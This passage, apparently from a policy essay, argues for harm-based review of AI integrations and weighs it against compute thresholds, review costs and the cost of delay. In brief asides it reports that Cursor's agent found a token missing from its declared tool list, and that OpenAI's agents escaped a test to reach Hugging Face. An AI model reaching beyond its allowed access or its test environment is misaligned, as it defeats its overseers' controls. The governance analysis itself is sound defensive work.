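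Direct evidence supports some of the checks that a high rating would trigger, such as the simple tests that Yuan and colleagues studied and HMRC's check of pay records. It is plausible that asking the four questions would lead people to run such checks, but there is no direct evidence for this. The questions would have flagged the eight cases here, but this proves little because the questions were based on those cases. A large company could learn more by requiring a random half of its teams to answer the questions, then comparing incidents and delays between the two halves a year later.

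### Too many forms, and forms that flatter

The obvious objection is that there are too many small integrations to review. The invented figures used earlier were a million integrations, 10,000 of them with dangerous powers. Spending five minutes on the questions for each of the million would take about 50 years of one person's work, spread over every company in the economy. A two-day review of each of the 10,000 would add about 90 years. That seems feasible, as long as the questions do narrow a million integrations down to 10,000.

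Safety standards that set checks by possible harm may put too many agents in the high-risk tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a typical agent that uses outside tools. The agent averages 2.08 across the framework's risk dimensions, but it scores a 3 for its reach into other systems and for the routes by which data could leak, and those two scores make it high risk. If an ordinary agent counts as high risk, most useful agents will too, and reviewers can't tell from the tier where to start. Ranking agents by their worst case avoids some of this problem, because the figures range from nothing to millions and a team can lower its own by adding a limit.

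Boston and colleagues offer some evidence that sorting by severity saves time. In their test, fixed rules sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people, cutting the reviewers' load by a factor of 43. But they ran the test on synthetic documents, and their monitors didn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, so reviewers would have had much less to read but been no more likely to see those errors.

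Another objection is that teams will rate their own work as harmless. Teams often do this sincerely. HMRC expected little trouble for families, and Boeing expected pilots to cope. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the business owner score the possible harm from one to ten and the chief risk officer countersign. This helps with a careless score, but the risk officer mostly sees the facts that the owner supplies. The scheme also measures an agent's tools from its declared list, and PocketOS's list would not have included the token that Cursor's agent found.

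It is better to ask for facts that a program can look up, such as whether a key can delete production data, because "Is this high risk?" invites a comforting answer. Companies could also build the questions into the systems that issue keys. The marketplace's payment system could withhold any key that can freeze payouts until someone sets a daily limit, so the limit would apply even if the employee had never heard of the screen.

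### Officials who want the harm

If Fox had filled in an honest form, McDonald would have learned where the rationales came from, but that probably wouldn't have stopped DOGE. As McMahon recounts, McDonald testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end, but he had already conceded that the decision was DOGE's.

The objection is right that these standards aren't designed to stop deliberate harm. The Department of Defense describes the purpose of its standard as protecting people and equipment from accidents. Preventing deliberate harm requires an outside party with the power to refuse, such as a court, or a payment office that won't act without a second authorised signature.

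If agencies had been required to file an assessment form before using AI on such decisions, a missing form would at least have been obvious on the first day. Instead, ChatGPT's role came out only through the lawsuit, and McMahon found that the government had misrepresented the first file it gave the court as complete. Noticing the missing form might have shortened the case, although the judge suspended the cancellations in 2025 without knowing about ChatGPT.

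### Dangerous models

Defenders of compute thresholds can object that this doesn't address their worry, which is that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could act against people's wishes in ways its makers can't control. A list of the model's permissions wouldn't reveal the first danger, because the harm would come from what a person does with the model's advice.

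The risk of disaster from advanced models may well deserve more attention than thin wrappers do. If these models bring a one in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, far more than anyone has linked to the eight cases. The probability is unknown, and researchers' estimates differ by large factors, but even a small chance of such a disaster outweighs many frozen payouts. Compute thresholds are also easy to administer, since only a few companies train models large enough to reach them.

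Integrations can be checked at the same time as models are tested for dangerous capabilities. Different people issue keys at a marketplace and test whether a model can help design a virus, so five minutes of a marketplace employee's time takes nothing from the virus testing. The two risks also overlap. OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face in July 2026 only because there was a route out of their test. Limiting what a model can access helps guard against a careless model and, to some extent, a dangerous one. But a sufficiently capable model might get around these limits, so they can't replace testing the model.

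### What waiting costs

The harm formula leaves out the great deal of good that simple tools do. Suppose each of the marketplace's 180 flagged fraudsters would have taken $1,000 from buyers that week. Even as written, the script does more good than harm, though to different people: it saves buyers $180,000 and does $99,000 of lasting harm to honest sellers. If the company held the script back for a month of review, and nobody caught the fraudsters in the meantime, buyers would lose about $720,000.

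That argument is much stronger against slow reviews than against checks in general. Three people could review all 1,170 flagged sellers in a week, spending five minutes on each, for perhaps $4,000 in wages. If they judged 90% of the sellers correctly, buyers would save $162,000 and honest sellers would lose $9,900. After wages, the script's net benefit would be about $148,000 a week, compared with $81,000 without the check.

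Checks can also do more harm than they prevent. If a hospital's tool picks out the most urgent scans, each week of delay may lead to deaths, and a second reading of each scan may use up the time the tool was meant to save. The hospital could start at once with a few dozen patients a day, compare the tool's order with a radiologist's, and expand its use as the results come in, much as HMRC did when it restarted its scheme. Patients outside the first group would wait as long as they do now. If the tool is good, this cap would deprive some of them of faster care, and most of those patients would never know.
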